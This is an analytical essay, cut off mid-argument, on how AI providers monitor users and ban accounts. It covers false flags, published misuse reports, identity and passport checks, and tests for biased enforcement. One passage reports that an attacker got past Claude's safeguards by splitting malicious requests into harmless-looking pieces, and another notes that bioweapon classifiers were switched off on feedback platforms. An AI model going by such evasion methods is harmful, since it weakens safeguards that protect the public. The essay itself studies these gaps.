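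### Why individuals may be more exposed to bans

Suppose 10,000 toxicologists work for drug companies that review their own flags, and another 10,000 work alone from personal accounts. A classifier treats both groups identically and wrongly flags 1% of each, or 100 people. The companies' reviewers know what their colleagues are working on and clear 98 of their 100. The provider's reviewers see only the text and clear 80 of the 100 who work alone. The provider then bans 20 innocent toxicologists, while the companies wrongly accuse two employees, who may face an awkward meeting instead of a ban.

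Real violations can also have different consequences for company and individual accounts. A company that catches an employee writing malware can deal with it internally, and the case may never appear in the provider's ban total. A freelancer who did the same thing would lose their account. If company accounts are more common in rich countries, as seems likely, this could raise the ban rate in poorer countries even if people everywhere behaved the same way.

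Businesses are also more likely to hear about a problem in time to respond. Microsoft notifies cloud customers when it detects possible abuse, and a customer who answers may avoid an interruption. OpenAI says only that it "may notify" users when it takes action.

A lawyer who works alone has the same duty of confidentiality as a large firm but can't easily get the same protection. Microsoft offers modified abuse monitoring only to customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme, and OpenAI has to approve each customer that wants its equivalent. Small businesses may also find it hard to get help. In May, Le (2026), a Microsoft customer using free credits for startups, complained on the company's support forum that a suspicious activity warning had stopped him deploying any model for days, and said he wouldn't pay for support to fix it. A moderator confirmed that abuse detection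 had temporarily blocked his account's OpenAI service. This single complaint doesn't show how often such blocks are mistaken.

Large firms probably suffer fewer wrongful bans than individuals, but each ban can shut out a whole company. If OpenAI's software raises a false alarm under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's staff can't read the text to clear the alarm unless the customer shares it. Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without human review. It can still restrict or suspend a customer that has opted out of human review, and it may ask that customer to accept it to lower the risk.

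Monitoring also varies with where customers store their data. OpenAI requires API customers who want to store data outside the United States, in regions such as Europe, India or Japan, to get approval for one of its arrangements that limit monitoring. Customers who store data in the United States don't need that approval. A company that keeps its data in India may therefore expose less text to OpenAI's staff than a similar company that keeps its data in Ohio.

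Some gaps in coverage are unrelated to customers' privacy. Anthropic runs classifiers meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Between May 2025 and April 2026, these classifiers did not run on the platforms where people gave feedback on its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms.

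### The cases that providers publish

Providers publish reports on some of what their investigators find. OpenAI, for example, released *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* in February 2026 and *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* that June. An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it.

| Report | What the accounts did | Type | Likely origin |
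|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Posed as a dating agency to defraud Indonesian men | Scam | Cambodia |
| February 2026 | Posed as lawyers who recover money lost to scams | Scam | Cambodia |
| February 2026 | Drafted deceptive emails to American officials and policy analysts | Social engineering | China |
| February 2026 | Edited reports on campaigns against critics of the Chinese government | Influence | China |
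| February 2026 | Wrote posts for a Russian network called Rybar | Influence | Russia |
| June 2026 | Blamed data centres for rising American electricity bills | Influence | China |
| June 2026 | Attacked American tariffs and technology policy | Influence | China |

The table leaves out two more influence operations from the February report, so at least four of the nine cases came from China. OpenAI's October 2025 report also included an operation from China.

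Anthropic publishes more cases. The next table counts the cases in four of the seven areas covered by its September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The table leaves out scams, biological misuse and distillation (training one AI model on another's answers).

| Type of misuse | China | Russia | Iran | Elsewhere or unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attacks | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
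| Influence operations | 0 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Surveillance | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Conventional weapons | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 8 | 5 | 5 | 13 | 31 |

China, Russia and Iran account for 18 of the 31 cases. Two Russian-speaking criminal groups are listed under "elsewhere or unclear" instead of Russia because their language doesn't show where they were. The other 13 cases also include a French advertising agency that ran about 70 fake news sites, a consultant who built a phone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, and an operation that Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates. Anthropic doesn't attribute any of the 31 cases to someone in the United States.

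### How investigators build a case

The June 2026 report shows the kind of evidence behind a ban. In the data centre case, the users wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and asked for short English comments in the voices of various Americans. Because OpenAI blocks access from China, they also used VPNs, which route a connection through another place to hide where it comes from.

Neither fact shows that someone is running a covert operation, but OpenAI had much more evidence. Accounts that looked fake had posted the comments and images on X. The users had also asked ChatGPT to polish work reports about building believable personas, keeping backup accounts and avoiding detection by social media companies. From this, OpenAI concluded that the users probably belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese company with provincial government clients.

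In the tariff case, one user called the accounts they ran a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with comments. The users told ChatGPT to draw President Trump but not Xi Jinping, and used vocabulary associated with China's public security system. OpenAI said it could not determine exactly which institution they belonged to.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that 1,000,000 accounts use ChatGPT in Simplified Chinese through a VPN, and 200 of them run covert operations. Banning accounts as covert operations based on language and VPN use alone would be right 0.02% of the time. Now suppose that half of the 200 operators, but only one in 100,000 of the other users, upload a report on running fake accounts. Bans based on all three facts would then affect 100 operators and about ten other users, so they would be right about 91% of the time, almost entirely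 because of the uploaded report.

OpenAI doesn't explain what first drew its investigators to these accounts. If it was something in the prompts, the users' language and VPN use only helped locate people already under suspicion. If investigators started from language and VPN use, they would also have examined many ordinary Chinese speakers, whom the report would leave out.

The signals mattered more in the February case about emails to American officials. The senders claimed to work for a consultancy in Hong Kong, but they wrote their prompts in Simplified characters, while people in Hong Kong typically use Traditional ones. OpenAI took this as a sign that they were in mainland China. It also noted that they were mostly active during mainland business hours, which is weak evidence of their location because Hong Kong, Taiwan, Singapore and Perth are in the same time zone. The case for a ban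 rested on better evidence, including requests for information about American individuals and federal buildings and for help with face-swapping software.

Investigators also ban people by association. Anthropic found nine accounts connected with a small Russian team that was writing software for attack drones, and eight of them had done only ordinary freelance work. Anthropic says that in weapons cases it bans every account it can link to the people responsible, so it probably banned those eight too. Their users seem to have been in Russia, where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, but the same practice could lead to a ban for a harmless colleague in a supported country.

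In a Chinese surveillance case, Anthropic noticed that two operations shared an exit point of a commercial VPN. Many unrelated customers can use the same exit point, so investigators would need further evidence before treating two of them as partners. Anthropic doesn't claim to have banned anyone for sharing an exit point alone.

One company's suspicions can also lead another to investigate. Anthropic started looking into a Kenyan influence operation after OpenAI passed on a tip about repeat offenders on its own platform. Anthropic investigated for itself before banning anyone, which is a sensible safeguard because a wrongful ban at one provider could otherwise lead to wrongful bans at others.

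### Distillation

Some of the largest published cases involve harm to the provider itself. In February 2026 Anthropic reported distillation campaigns that had used about 24,000 accounts. The Bangladeshi operator of a fake news network described in Anthropic's September report used 29 accounts.

Distillation is hard to recognise from a single prompt, because a request for a worked maths solution looks the same whether a student or a rival company sends it. Investigators presumably have to rely on volume, repetition and signs that accounts are linked. Resellers, and researchers who generate large sets of test questions, might show similar patterns. People who buy access through a reseller because they can't get it directly could then lose it without having copied anything, though it is unclear how often that happens.

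Distillation may also create safety risks, for instance if the copy lacks the original's safeguards. But Anthropic also has a commercial interest in stopping it, so the number of accounts involved isn't a reliable measure of danger to the public.

### Where the abuse is, or where investigators look

The concentration of cases in China, Russia and Iran may mean that organised misuse is more common there, or that investigators look there more often.

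There is good evidence that much of the abuse is real. The FBI had issued a public alert about the fake lawyers whom OpenAI traced to Cambodia, and in 2023 journalists had described a surveillance product that closely matches one Anthropic later found being built with Claude. The governments of China and Iran run large surveillance systems, so it would be surprising if none of their staff or contractors tried the best available AI models. This evidence confirms individual cases, but it doesn't show that each country's share of the cases matches its share of the misuse.

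Evidence also suggests that where providers direct their attention affects what they find. OpenAI says its mission includes work against "authoritarian regimes and their proxies", which makes it more likely to look for a Chinese operation than an Australian one. Both of its June cases concerned attacks on American technology policy or on OpenAI itself. The company found little sign that real people had paid attention to the attacks, but it published the cases because of what they revealed about the operators' intentions.

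Anthropic explains how it found each of the nine influence operations. Two cases began with outside tips, two with internal detections and five with investigations by its own staff. Staff found one of those five, the French agency's network, while already investigating influence operations in the region. Tips reflect the interests of the groups that send them. The tip about a Russian operation in the Central African Republic came from All Eyes on Wagner, which tracks the Russian mercenary company Wagner and would be unlikely to report a Brazilian scam.

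Published cases can't settle the question because the number of cases found means little without the number of investigations, as with the provider that reviewed one group more than another. Neither company's report gives the total number of investigations the company opened for each country, including those that found nothing.

Anthropic also filters what it publishes, picking its most notable and novel cases, so the tenth romance scam from the same place may go unmentioned even if scams are far more common than drone software. Its table includes cases linked to France and the Emirates, which is evidence against the idea that its investigators look only at America's rivals. But readers can learn little from the table about how hard the investigators look in each place.

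The published cases are a tiny share of all bans. Even if each of the 31 cases had involved 100 accounts, which is probably too many, the total would be 3,100, or about 0.03% of the 11.4 million accounts that Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026. The 24,000 distillation accounts would be about 0.2%.

Investigations may affect many more users than the reports describe, because Anthropic builds automated detections from what it finds. The Kenyan operator asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 tweets that would look spontaneous, and used the same method to advertise shops. A detection based on that pattern could flag Kenyan marketers who have nothing to do with politics. Anthropic doesn't disclose its rules, and a good rule would use several signs at once. But if investigators have studied 18 operations from three countries and none from a fourth, their detections will probably work better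 on habits common in those three. This could start a feedback loop like the one seen in predictive policing.

### Cyber attacks, biology and legitimate experts

AI providers prioritize cyber attacks and biological weapons in almost all their monitoring. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards searches for both, even though it gives customers a lot of control. The potential harm justifies a low threshold for flagging users, but most of the people caught by that threshold are those whose work involves the same subjects.

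Suppose 1,000,000 accounts ask about dangerous pathogens, and ten of them belong to people who want to make a weapon. A classifier that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others will flag about 1,000 innocent accounts, so fewer than 1% of its flags will be correct. Most of the wrongly flagged accounts will probably belong to microbiologists, medical students and vaccine researchers, because they ask most of the questions. Given the stakes, sending every flag to a reviewer would be worthwhile, but automatically banning accounts based on the flag alone would not.

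The best published evidence that this happens to security workers is the Clio study, which found that Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged harmless questions about security and network programming. It is unclear how many security researchers or biologists have lost accounts. Users may not always have known that a classifier had acted on their requests. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that Anthropic promised in June 2026 to tell people when it rejects or downgrades a request on national security grounds. Notices like these should help outsiders learn about mistakes, since a biologist who gets a worse answer without explanation may conclude that the model is bad at biology.

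Security work is especially hard to monitor because attackers and defenders use the same tools. Several of the attackers in Anthropic's September report used PentAGI, a publicly available framework for AI agents that probe systems for weaknesses. One criminal who hacked and extorted companies also claimed to have collected bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting security flaws, of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of his victims. A record of bounty payments is therefore some evidence of honest work but does not prove it.

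Innocent developers can also be blamed for someone else's attack. A French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer. To the provider, the traffic appeared to come from the keys' owners. A company using Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would get an alert if the software detected signs of stolen credentials, and its security team could cancel the key. A lone developer who accidentally published a key with some code might first learn of the theft when the provider bans their account.

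Classifiers also do worse against people who know how to avoid them. In one Iranian case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the user broke the work into small, harmless-looking pieces. A student who asks directly how a piece of malware works may therefore attract more attention than a professional attacker who never mentions malware.

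One response is verified-access programmes, which check who users are and what work they do, then give approved users more freedom with sensitive subjects. FIS, a banking technology company, tests Anthropic's most advanced models against its own systems through one such programme, Anthropic's Project Glasswing. These programmes could reduce false flags because the provider no longer has to infer a person's profession from their prompts.

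Verification most helps people whose profession is easy to prove. A bank's security team has an employer, a contract and a company email address, while a self-taught bug hunter in Lagos may have none of these but do equally useful work. If approved users get fewer flags while everyone else faces a low threshold, verification will lower the total number of mistakes but concentrate the remaining ones on independent experts. Providers could reduce this problem by accepting other evidence, such as a history of responsibly reported flaws, but they would need to check it carefully, since the extortionist had also received two bounty payments.

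Looser rules would also attract impostors. Anthropic found criminals trying to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes. One group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days while seeking an unreleased Claude model. The group failed, but such attempts give providers a reason to demand stronger proof of identity, which honest users will find much harder to supply in some countries than in others.

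## Location, identity and payment checks

When a provider bans someone for fraud or for being in the wrong country, its evidence is often an internet address, a phone number, a payment card or a passport. Even a classifier that read every language perfectly would not prevent mistakes in bans based on this evidence.

### What the signals show

Fraudsters and people evading regional limits leave similar traces, and so do many people who are doing neither.

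| Signal | What it helps a provider detect | Lawful users who share it |
|---|---|---|
| IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection | The country a user connects from, or many accounts run from one place | Travellers, and people whose mobile network, campus or office shares one address |
| VPN or proxy | Attempts to hide a location | Staff on a company VPN, and people avoiding censorship |
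| Phone number | The user's country, and bulk sign-ups, since numbers cost money | Migrants who keep their old number |
| Payment card | Stolen cards, and false claims about location | Foreign students, and people whose relatives pay |
| Shared device | One operator with many accounts, or a banned user coming back | Families, library users and buyers of second-hand laptops |
| Identity document | Invented people, duplicates and children | Citizens living abroad, and refugees without the accepted papers |

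Shared internet addresses provide some of the best evidence of uneven effects. Many mobile networks, especially in poorer countries, put hundreds of customers behind one address, so one person's bad behaviour can count against the rest. In *One IP address, many users*, Cloudflare researchers Giotsas and Fayed (2025) reported that websites throttled shared addresses about three times as often as other addresses, although traffic from shared addresses was no more likely to come from bots. The study covered ordinary websites, and no AI provider has published a similar comparison.

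A provider would normally combine several signals instead of banning people for one. That helps only if the signals are independent. Suppose 1% of new accounts are fraudulent, and a foreign phone number, a foreign card and a VPN are each five times as common among fraudsters as among honest users. A system that treats the signals as independent multiplies the odds of fraud by 5 three times, which gives an account with all three a 56% chance of being fraudulent. But a student who has just moved to Canada from Nigeria may have all three because of the move. If the three together are only as informative as one, the chance is about 5%.

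Payment rules can affect the same student. As of June 2025, Anthropic's support pages told customers whose cards were declined to check that their billing address matched the card's country of origin and was in a supported billing location. Someone who lives in Toronto and pays with a Nigerian card can only match the card's country by giving an old address. Failing the check leads to a refused payment rather than a ban, but giving the old address creates a mismatch that might later look like deceit.

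### Supported countries and foreign owners

Anthropic's consumer terms make its Supported Regions Policy a condition of using Claude. According to Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026), the policy excludes anyone physically in an unsupported region, such as Russia or China. It also excludes companies registered there and companies controlled by people or organisations there, wherever those companies operate.

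Meduza, a Russian news outlet that publishes from exile, adds that employees of companies registered in an unsupported region are excluded even if they live in a supported one. An accountant in Armenia who works remotely for a Moscow firm would be barred, though it is less clear whether she could use a personal account to plan a holiday. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) describes the same rule as covering companies and does not mention their staff.

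In November 2026, Russian media reported these limits as new. Anthropic had published a revised usage policy on 8 October, effective 12 November, and its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says most of the changes clarify existing rules. Meduza compared the May and November versions of the supported-regions page and found them identical.

The ownership limit, introduced in September 2025, excludes any company that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions. A Singapore firm that is 60% owned by a Shanghai company is excluded even if all its staff and customers are in Singapore. Anthropic argued that the law in places like China can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, largely regardless of what the people who work there want. It was also concerned about distillation, in which a company trains its own model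 on another model's outputs.

That argument concerns what a government could make a company do, so it applies even to a company that has behaved well. It is a stronger reason to exclude a defence supplier than a restaurant chain, but a simple ownership rule is much easier to enforce than a judgment about each firm. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer quoted in Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*, called the rule the first formal, public prohibition of its kind by a major American AI company. An Anthropic executive put its cost in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", which gave the company some reason not to adopt it lightly.

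OpenAI and Google each publish a list of supported countries, and neither list includes mainland China. OpenAI warns that using or offering its services in unsupported countries can lead to suspension. Since 20 November 2026 it has also screened outside services that connect users directly to its models, and EconoTimes reports that these services must investigate suspected violations. Their users might therefore face checks by both the service and OpenAI.

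All these company rules depend on location, registration or control. The American government, however, imposed a rule based on the nationality of individual users. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*). Anthropic called the order disproportionate and disabled both models worldwide. A provider that has never asked most users for a passport has almost no other way to exclude foreigners at short notice. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July.

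### Bans after a Russian passport

Anthropic began checking some users' identities in April 2026. Its revised privacy policy, in force since 8 July, lets it ask Free, Pro and Max users to verify their age or identity. The policy does not apply to business subscriptions, so here too individuals are more exposed than companies. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* (2026) suggested that the company might want identity checks to bring back the two blocked models. That may explain the revised policy, but not the first checks, which began two months before the order.

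The user uploads a document to Persona, an outside verification company, and may have to take a live selfie. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the check accepts original passports, driving licences and national identity cards from most countries, but not digital or temporary paper documents, and it can fail if the document has expired. Most people can easily meet these conditions, but it is harder for a refugee with temporary papers or an emigrant who can't safely visit the consulate to renew a passport.

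Being asked to verify one's identity may itself be a sign of suspicion. Anthropic says it checks people who want certain capabilities, and also checks users as part of routine integrity work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) adds that access from an unsupported area or unauthorised resale of Claude can also lead to a check.

The bans came in two waves. Users in Russia began to report losing their accounts on 1 October, according to The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026). Anthropic's letters cited suspicious signals that pointed to a breach of its rules. One banned user was an executive at the Russian technology company Yandex, and another said he had paid $200 a month for more than a year. Jin (2026), in *Anthropic массово блокирует аккаунты Claude за VPN*, linked the bans to VPN use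 and noted that Anthropic had announced no change of policy. Users who were in Russia were breaking a published rule.

The complaints in late October differed because some came from people who said they lived elsewhere. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) collected posts from Reddit, X and Telegram. A Russian citizen on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude, said he lost his account immediately after uploading his passport. Anthropic had charged him for his subscription two days earlier. Users in Georgia and Armenia with Russian documents described similar bans. Another user said he could only export his data after the ban and that his appeal failed.

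The user in Georgia published a letter which said that Anthropic's automated systems had found many signals of usage policy violations and that staff had confirmed them, but the letter did not name a violation. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) noted that nobody had independently authenticated the letter or shown that nationality alone caused any of the bans.

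The written policy does not mention nationality or citizenship. Anthropic's help page on identity checks adds only one ground for a ban, being under 18, to the three the company gives elsewhere. On the same page, Anthropic promises that it uses verification data "to confirm who you are and not for any other purposes". Banning people because of the country on their passports would be difficult to reconcile with this promise.

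At least three explanations fit the complaints. Anthropic, or a setting in its verification system, may have treated a Russian passport as grounds for a ban. It may also have treated the passport as evidence that the holder lived in Russia unless they proved otherwise. Meduza reports that the banned users included people who lived outside Russia but had no residence permit elsewhere, which fits the second explanation slightly better. Or the passport may have had little to do with the bans, and the accounts might already have been under suspicion because of past VPN use, a Russian phone number or a Russian employer, with the identity check as the last step before a ban.

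The timing makes the third explanation less likely, but the complaints are a poor sample because people who upload a Russian passport and keep their account have little reason to post about it.

Reports from holders of Chinese passports are mixed, although China is also an unsupported country. EconoTimes mentions one user whose passport passed the review but who later lost access, and another whom Anthropic approved on 31 October and banned after a second check on 12 November. Others kept using Claude after submitting Chinese passports. Their continued access is evidence against an automatic ban on every passport from an unsupported country, but it doesn't rule out a rule for Russian passports only, or one that Anthropic applied inconsistently.

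If a provider did use passports to guess where people live, the method could look accurate in its own figures. Suppose 10,000 users verify with a Russian passport, and 8,000 of them live in Russia while 2,000 have emigrated. If the provider bans them all, 80% of the bans will be correct. But all 2,000 emigrants will lose their accounts without having broken the location rule, and a French citizen living in Moscow who uses a good VPN will still pass the check.

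As of 30 October Anthropic had not publicly addressed the complaints, and no later reply is known. By 12 November it had not said how many identity checks it had run or how many accounts it had closed after them. A one-line statement that a Russian passport is not a reason for a ban would have answered much of the criticism, though Anthropic's silence doesn't show that the complaints are right.

The reason stated for a ban can also be wrong. TMTPost's *Claude封号简史* describes a Chinese user who knew that Claude wasn't available in mainland China and at first wrote to it only in English as a precaution. The user could have accepted a ban for being in China, but after more than a year the company banned the account because its system had concluded that the user was under 18. A provider that counted bans by stated reason would record this one under child safety and slightly undercount its location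 bans.

### Mistakes at Google and OpenAI

In November 2026 Google admitted a mistake of this kind. A developer called Noah had to pass an identity check before he could use the models in Antigravity, Google's coding app. He said Google disabled his whole account while he was trying to verify, according to *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026). Google restored the account within a day and called the suspension "a mistake on our part". It blamed systems that look for signs of account hijacking, which it compared with a bank's fraud monitoring, and said the ban had nothing to do with his use of AI.

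A second developer, Ed Andersen, said that Google froze his payments account when he tried to pay for fried chicken with his phone. The freeze stopped his advertising income, which in turn removed his YouTube channel from the programme that pays creators. The harm from this false flag depended more on how many services were connected to the account than on the flag itself. Google says it normally warns people who misuse Gemini or Antigravity and then disables only that service, but this doesn't protect people whom the anti-hijacking system flags.

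OpenAI also suspended some accounts by mistake in June 2026. The two companies' errors show that such systems can make serious mistakes about legitimate customers, even at companies with plenty of money and engineers. Nothing suggests that either error harmed one nationality or group more than others.

Even if the error affected all groups equally, the remedy could help some more than others. Google promised to let many more people recover their accounts by text message, which works better for someone who has had the same phone number for ten years than for someone who gave up their number when they emigrated. Millions of people also saw Noah's post, and a Google DeepMind employee replied, while most users have only an appeal form.

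### Evidence from banks

Banks have used similar checks for much longer. Laws against money laundering and terrorist financing require them to identify their customers and report suspicious payments. A bank risks a large fine if it misses a criminal but loses only one customer if it wrongly closes an ordinary account, so it has good reason to close accounts when in doubt.

*Banking While Muslim* (2023), a national survey by the Institute for Social Policy and Understanding, an American research group that studies Muslim communities, found that 27% of Muslims had faced difficulties with banks, compared with 12% of the general public. The question covered more than closures and the answers were self-reported, so the survey can't show how much of the gap came from anti-laundering checks. Some of it could reflect differences in how people bank, such as how often they send money abroad. But sending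 money to relatives abroad is legal, and a system that treats it as suspicious will keep flagging the communities that do it most.

In *Ethnical discrimination in Europe* (2018), Stefan, Holzmeister and colleagues emailed 1,218 banks in seven European countries to ask for contact details, using typical local names for some senders and Arabic-sounding names for others. The banks were substantially less likely to reply to the Arabic-sounding names, both in towns and in the countryside, and whether the sender was interested in a loan or an investment. The emails were otherwise equivalent, so the senders' conduct can't explain the difference. However, the study measured how staff treat potential customers, not how software monitors existing ones.

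An American court case shows how crude name checks can go wrong. TransUnion, a company that sells credit reports, offered businesses an alert if a customer might be on the US Treasury's list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other people Americans may not do business with. It compared only first and last names, not dates of birth. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because of such an alert.

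Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people whose TransUnion files carried an alert for a possible match to the list. TransUnion had sent 1,853 of those files to businesses within the seven months at issue, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that only those people had suffered enough harm to sue. The case didn't measure errors by ethnicity, but people are much more likely to share a name with someone on the list in communities where the listed names are common.

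None of this evidence compares how often accounts are wrongly closed for users of different nationalities who behave the same way, so it can't show how large the gap at an AI provider might be. AI providers also don't have a bank's legal duty to identify every customer, so they have more freedom to drop a check that works badly and less excuse for keeping it.

### What the law requires

Discrimination law often treats nationality differently from ethnic origin. The EU's Race Equality Directive forbids ethnic discrimination in the supply of services but expressly excludes differences of treatment based on nationality. A company may still breach the directive if it uses a criterion other than ethnicity. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice considered an electricity company that had put its meters out of reach, six metres up, in a mainly Roma district of a Bulgarian town. The court held that such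 a practice could be discrimination, and that even a resident who wasn't Roma could complain.

Another EU law, the Geo-blocking Regulation, forbids traders from refusing many online services to customers in the EU because of their nationality or where in the EU they live. It also covers non-EU citizens who live in the EU, so it would probably apply to a Russian living in Berlin who was refused an account because of his passport, unless EU or national law required the refusal.

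British law counts nationality as part of race. A British court could therefore treat a ban on Russian passports as direct discrimination, which a company generally can't justify by showing that it had a good purpose. A ban on VPNs that happened to affect foreigners more would be indirect discrimination at most, and lawful if it was a proportionate means to a legitimate aim. New Zealand's Human Rights Act also covers discrimination by nationality or citizenship in services offered to the public. If the New Zealand resident's account is accurate and he was banned because of his passport, he might have a claim there, though he would have to enforce it against a company in California.

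California's Unruh Civil Rights Act forbids businesses to discriminate by national origin, citizenship or immigration status. But it protects only people within the state and usually requires proof of intentional discrimination, so it would do little for someone in Tbilisi flagged by a badly designed score.

Data protection law governs how a company reaches its decision. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company must keep personal data accurate and collect no more than it needs. Using face scans to identify people requires explicit consent or another special justification. People can also ask for a copy of their data, which could reveal the country a provider had recorded for them.

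The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Where it allows them, people can generally ask for human review and contest the result. The rule still applies if a staff member simply approves whatever the software recommends. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam found that humans had played little more than a symbolic part in Uber's decisions to remove some drivers from its app for alleged fraud.

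Losing a chatbot is usually less serious than losing a job, so a court might not give a banned Claude user the same protection. A freelance programmer who depends on Claude Code would have a better case. According to the letter published by the user in Georgia, staff had reviewed the signals, and such a claim would depend heavily on whether that review was real.

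## Testing whether a difference in bans is unfair

Accusations of discrimination usually start with a difference in ban rates. Suppose a provider bans 300 of its 10,000 Turkish users and 100 of its 10,000 Danish users. A careful review of the bans might show that nearly all 400 users broke the rules. But it wouldn't cover the other 19,600 users, so nobody could tell whether Turkish users break the rules three times as often or the provider misses most of the Danish violators.

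This problem arises wherever people learn the truth only about the cases they check. *Assessing racial inequality in COVID-19 testing with Bayesian threshold tests* (2020) deals with it in medicine, where tests revealed infections only in people who took them. Researchers who study police searches have worked on it the longest, because officers learn whether someone is carrying drugs only by searching them. These researchers have developed most of the tests a provider could use.

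### Conduct, rules and errors

For a study in *Nature*, Mosleh and colleagues sampled 9,000 Twitter users who had posted hashtags about the American presidential election in October 2020, half of them for Donald Trump and half for Joe Biden. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group, according to MIT Sloan's *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024).

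The Trump group had also shared four times as many links to low-quality news sites. Liberal fact-checkers might have rated conservative sites harshly, so the researchers collected ratings of 60 sites from politically balanced groups of ordinary people as well as from eight fact-checkers. Both sets of ratings produced the same pattern, and so did ratings by Republicans alone, according to MIT Sloan. A neutral rule against spreading unreliable news would therefore have affected Trump supporters more. The study doesn't prove that Twitter's enforcement was neutral, because it compares suspensions with what users had shared and doesn't include Twitter's reason for each suspension.

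A later study does not rely on experts. X (formerly Twitter) lets users propose notes on misleading posts, and publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, found that 70% of the 19,569 English-language notes that passed this test were on posts by Republicans. A random sample of posts contained more by Democrats, so the difference was not due to Republicans posting more.

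In *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021) asked 909 American social media users whether a platform had removed their account in the past year for reasons they disagreed with. Conservatives said yes more often than moderates (21% vs. 10%), transgender people more often than others (19% vs. 10%), and Black people more often than white people (16% vs. 10%).

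The researchers then analysed the removals that 207 people from these three groups described. Among the conservatives, 20% described posts that were clearly false, compared with 3% of each of the other two groups, so the conservatives' gap probably came partly from conduct. Among the transgender participants, 21% described posts that a platform had removed as adult content although they seemed to follow its guidelines. These included material about gender surgery, which Facebook explicitly allowed, so these removals were probably errors. Other removals came from the rules themselves. One transgender participant lost a post about their own sexual assault in which they called men trash. Platforms often treat insults to men the same as insults to minorities, and people can reasonably disagree about whether they should.

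These results are rough. Haimson and colleagues could not check what the platforms had removed, so they judged posts from the participants' descriptions. They also asked only about removals that people disagreed with, so a group that disagrees more readily would report more of them. The researchers describe themselves as politically liberal, which may have influenced whether they judged a post to be a clear violation or a grey area.

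An AI provider's bans can differ between groups for the same three reasons, and each needs a different remedy. More accurate classifiers would help people the provider misreads, but not an accountant in Armenia whose employer is in Moscow.

### Comparing hit rates

The obvious way to account for differences in conduct is to compare similar users, which statisticians call a benchmark test. For example, a provider could compare ban rates among Turkish and Danish users who have the same kind of subscription and send the same number of messages. But the ban decisions may have depended on something the comparison leaves out. *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2017) gives the example of a driver who behaves evasively. If evasive drivers are more likely to carry drugs, and one group is evasive more often, a comparison that leaves out evasiveness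 will show discrimination where there is none. When an outside researcher compares bans, the missing information is usually the text of the conversations.

In 1957, the economist Gary Becker proposed a way around this, now known as the outcome test. It compares how decisions turn out, so the researcher doesn't need to know what evidence they were based on. If a bank's Black borrowers repay their loans more often than its white borrowers, the bank has probably been turning down Black applicants whom it would have accepted if they were white. Because a ban is a punishment, a lower rate of rule-breaking among a group's banned accounts suggests bias against that group. If 90% of banned Danish accounts broke the rules but only 60% of banned Turkish ones did, the provider seems to ban Turkish users on weaker evidence.

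Knowles, Persico and Todd (2001), in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, applied the idea to traffic stops in Maryland, where police were much more likely to search African-American drivers. The results were consistent with no racial prejudice. Their argument relies on a model in which police and drivers respond to each other. If officers found drugs more often when they searched one group, unprejudiced officers would search that group more and its members would carry drugs less, until the hit rate (the share of searches that find drugs) was the same for every group. Prejudiced officers would keep searching a group they disliked even after its hit rate had fallen below the others'.

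The model works only if drivers know how likely the police are to search them, and critics find this implausible. Scam operations that track which of their accounts get banned come close to meeting this condition, but a student who writes violent fiction doesn't know how closely the provider is monitoring them.

Knowles and colleagues point out that their test works even if researchers can see only part of what the police saw. That is much of the reason the test is popular, but it has a serious flaw.

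### Why equal standards can give unequal hit rates

Suppose a provider flags every account that is at least 50% likely to have broken the rules, given everything the provider can see. It applies this standard to two groups and flags 1,000 accounts in each. In group A, 500 of the flagged accounts are 60% likely to have broken the rules and 500 are 90% likely, so about 750 will be violators, a hit rate of 75%. In group B, 900 are 60% likely and 100 are 90% likely, so about 630 will be violators, a hit rate of 63%.

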